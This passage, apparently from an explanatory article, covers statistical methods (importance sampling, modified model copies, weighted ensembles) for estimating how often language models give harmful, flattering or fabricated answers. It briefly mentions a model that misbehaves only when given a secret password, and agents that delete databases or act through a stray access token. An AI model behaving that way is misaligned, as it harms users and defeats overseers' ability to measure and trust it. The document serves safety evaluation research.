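| Begins with a warning | 9 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |

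The true total is 10 in a million. The method is right on average, but nearly every test gives a badly wrong answer. If the tester draws 1,000 answers from the modified model, there is a 90% chance that none of the harmful ones begins with a warning. The estimate is then about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value. It comes from about 500 hits with identical weights, so its estimated error is only about 3%. In most of the other tests, exactly one harmful answer begins with a warning, and it adds 0.09 / 1,000, or 90 in a million, which makes the estimate about nine times too high.

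Two properties of q determine the error. Let r be the share of draws from q that are failures, and let D be the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. Then:

relative error = √((1 − r + D) / (r × N))

In the fair-coin example, r is 1/64 and D is zero, because every hit has the same weight. In the example with two kinds of answer, r is about a half but D is about 4,000, so a 10% error takes about 810,000 draws, which is still 12 times better than plain sampling. A tester who stops at 1,000 draws usually can't tell that D is large, because the sample is missing the draws that would reveal it.

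### Rare inputs to a small model

Current work on this problem in language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). To study rare inputs, Wu and Hilton ran three very small models at temperature zero, so that only the input was random. They fed the models strings of random tokens, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish text, and measured how often each model predicted a particular next token. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured for reference by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. A one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the smallest reference values could easily be wrong by half.

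Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. To construct q, one method calculated how much each input token tended to raise the model's score for the target, then made the helpful tokens more common. Another changed whole inputs one token at a time, which let it find useful combinations of tokens. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones, where combinations probably matter more.

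Both importance sampling methods did better than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity without finding an input that causes the event. But Wu and Hilton give an example where importance sampling would fail. If a program scrambles its input with the SHA-256 hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. The probability is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password could cause the same problem.

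*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* used the same models and found that, in practice, importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events. The better of the two extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method splits a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event might become nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each. This method did best overall when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but that extrapolation method did best when underestimates counted much more. A developer deciding whether to release a model may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high, since a false zero could hide a real danger.

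Wu and Hilton also connect this work to searches that find failures without giving their rate, like the one used on aircraft. Any such search can be used to estimate the failure rate if the tester can calculate p(x)/q(x) for the inputs the search tries.

### Harmful answers under repeated sampling

Angell and colleagues kept the input fixed and studied the random variation in a model's answers. Their repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests gave these results for all five models:

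| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. The last column required more than 15 million answers, and it still doesn't distinguish a request that fails once in 10,000 tries from one that fails half the time.

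To estimate the probabilities with less computation, the researchers made a modified copy of each model that gave harmful answers more often. A stronger modification produces more harmful answers but makes the copy's answers less like the original's, so the weights vary more. They tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests, then used the most promising setting for all of them.

Estimates based on 1,000 answers per request from the copy mostly agreed with those based on 10,000 answers from the original model. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless questions that sometimes drew flattery or invented facts, and it saved more samples on flattery, which was rarer.

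The comparison with plain sampling can't confirm the smallest estimates. If the probability of failure is 1 in 1,000, a plain sample of 10,000 answers contains about ten failures, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the sample contains about one failure, and the researchers left out requests for which it contained none. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, and for the most harmful of 25 rewordings, 0.15%. Plain sampling can check the 0.15% estimate but not the smaller one, which could be falsely low in the way described above.

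*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates for three categories of harm were wrong by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14% to 26% for the paper's own method. This is weak evidence about rare events, because the probabilities being estimated ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. The average of five runs of plain sampling, each of the same size, would typically have been wrong by 7% to 28%. In two of the three categories, the modified copy also gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so the retest may not have reproduced the method well.

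The alternative from Liu and colleagues uses only the original model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. If it replaces an answer that has a weight of 1/1,000 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the total weight stays the same. In a test on a very small story-writing model, with an event that had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

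The new method's main advantage is that its samples remain useful if someone later changes the definition of failure. In another test, the researchers lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories almost seven times as common, and reused the old samples. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low, because its modified model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The new method's errors ranged from 1% to 14%.

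### Words that appear once in a billion texts

To test importance sampling on much rarer outputs, Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could check. Most of their 319 events were harmless. For example, GPT-2 Small continues "Once upon a time", and the event is that a particular word or fragment appears in the next ten tokens. "Promise" appears about once in 2,000 texts and "ActionCode" about once in 870 million.

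They could measure these probabilities without waiting for the word to appear, because a language model calculates the probability of every token at each step. Suppose it gives a word a chance of 1 in 10 billion at each of ten steps. That text counts as 1 in a billion in the average, even if the word never appears in it. With about a million texts, the researchers measured even the rarest of these events to within about 1%. They didn't let the estimation methods use this shortcut, since it wouldn't be available for most real failures.

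For each event, they trained a modified copy of the model to produce the word more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. These are their results for five fragments:

| Fragment | True frequency per billion texts | Share of the copy's texts that contain it | Estimated frequency per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 615,940 | 62% | 619,270 |
| atten | 11,463 | 17% | 7,479 |
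| iminary | 1,784 | 31% | 2,423 |
| sembly | 118 | 35% | 94 |
| soDeliveryDate | 14.4 | 26% | 12.9 |

The copy produced "soDeliveryDate" about 18 million times as often as the original did. Correcting for this with importance weights gave an estimate within 11% of the true value. The largest error in the table is 36%. Another method, which explores possible texts by rewriting their endings, never produced any of the three rarest fragments, even with more computing time.

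Importance sampling reduced computing time most for the rarest words. For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Yang and colleagues calculated how many ten-token texts each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Importance sampling needed about 350 texts, and plain sampling needed about 87 million. Importance sampling took about four minutes, including the time to train the copy, while plain sampling took almost five days. Across texts of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, importance sampling reduced computing time for words this rare by an average factor of more than 800 at every level of accuracy they compared.

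A small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 128 texts per estimate after training, 95% of estimates for GPT-2's rarest words were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For a one-in-a-billion event, the estimates would range from 1 in 15 billion to about 1 in 70 million. That would be too wide to compare two similar models, but narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million one.

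The savings in computing time shrank when the event required several words. For texts containing "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, which happens about four times in a million, the saving was 11-fold, including training. For common events, training takes more computing time than it saves. Estimating how often "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order, about once in 400 texts, took about 60 times as much computing time with importance sampling as with plain sampling.

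### What a deployed agent would require

Both studies that use modified copies need access to the model's weights. Developers have the weights of their own models, but outside testers usually don't have them for commercial models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer.

Model size is a less certain obstacle. Yang and colleagues used small models partly because they repeated each estimate many times for hundreds of events, which a developer who wants one estimate wouldn't have to do. But Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy on similarly rare words, and nobody has shown how the required computation grows for models hundreds of times larger.

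Long action sequences are a more basic problem, because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios p/q for all its tokens. If that ratio is 1.1 at every token, the weight is about 117 after 50 tokens and more than 10^20 after 500. Yang and colleagues kept the weights manageable for up to 50 tokens, but an agent may write many thousands in one task. Text that the agent only reads doesn't affect the weight. A tool's reply cancels out of p/q as long as the tool responds the same way to the original model and the copy.

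The tools would also have to be simulated, because a copy that deletes a database in a quarter of its runs can't safely run on a live system. OpenAI's method of having a second model imitate tool replies might help, but any mistakes in the simulation would carry over into the estimate.

Measuring rare failures also requires a judge that almost never raises false alarms. Suppose an automated judge wrongly reports a failure in one in 10,000 harmless runs, and the true failure rate is one in a billion. Importance sampling would converge on about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times too high, because it estimates how often the judge reports a failure. Missed failures distort the estimate much less. If the judge misses half of them and raises no false alarms, the estimate is half the true rate. Yang and colleagues avoided both kinds of error with their word events, because a program can check without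 error whether a word is present.

Evaluators also have to define the failure in advance and find a measure that rises as the model gets closer to it. If the failure is producing a particular word, the model's probability for that word is enough. If the failure is an agent doing something destructive, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. The measure has to cover all the important ways of failing, or the modified copy will produce some of them too rarely and the estimate will usually be too low.

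Finally, each estimate applies to one fixed input. Yang and colleagues train a new copy for each event, which takes about three and a half minutes for GPT-2 and ten-token texts, so 1,000 prompts would take about 60 hours. Angell and colleagues avoid this repeated training by using one copy for all their requests. With either method, an estimate for PocketOS's agent in a project folder without the stray access token could have been accurate for that folder but far too low for the one where the agent actually worked.
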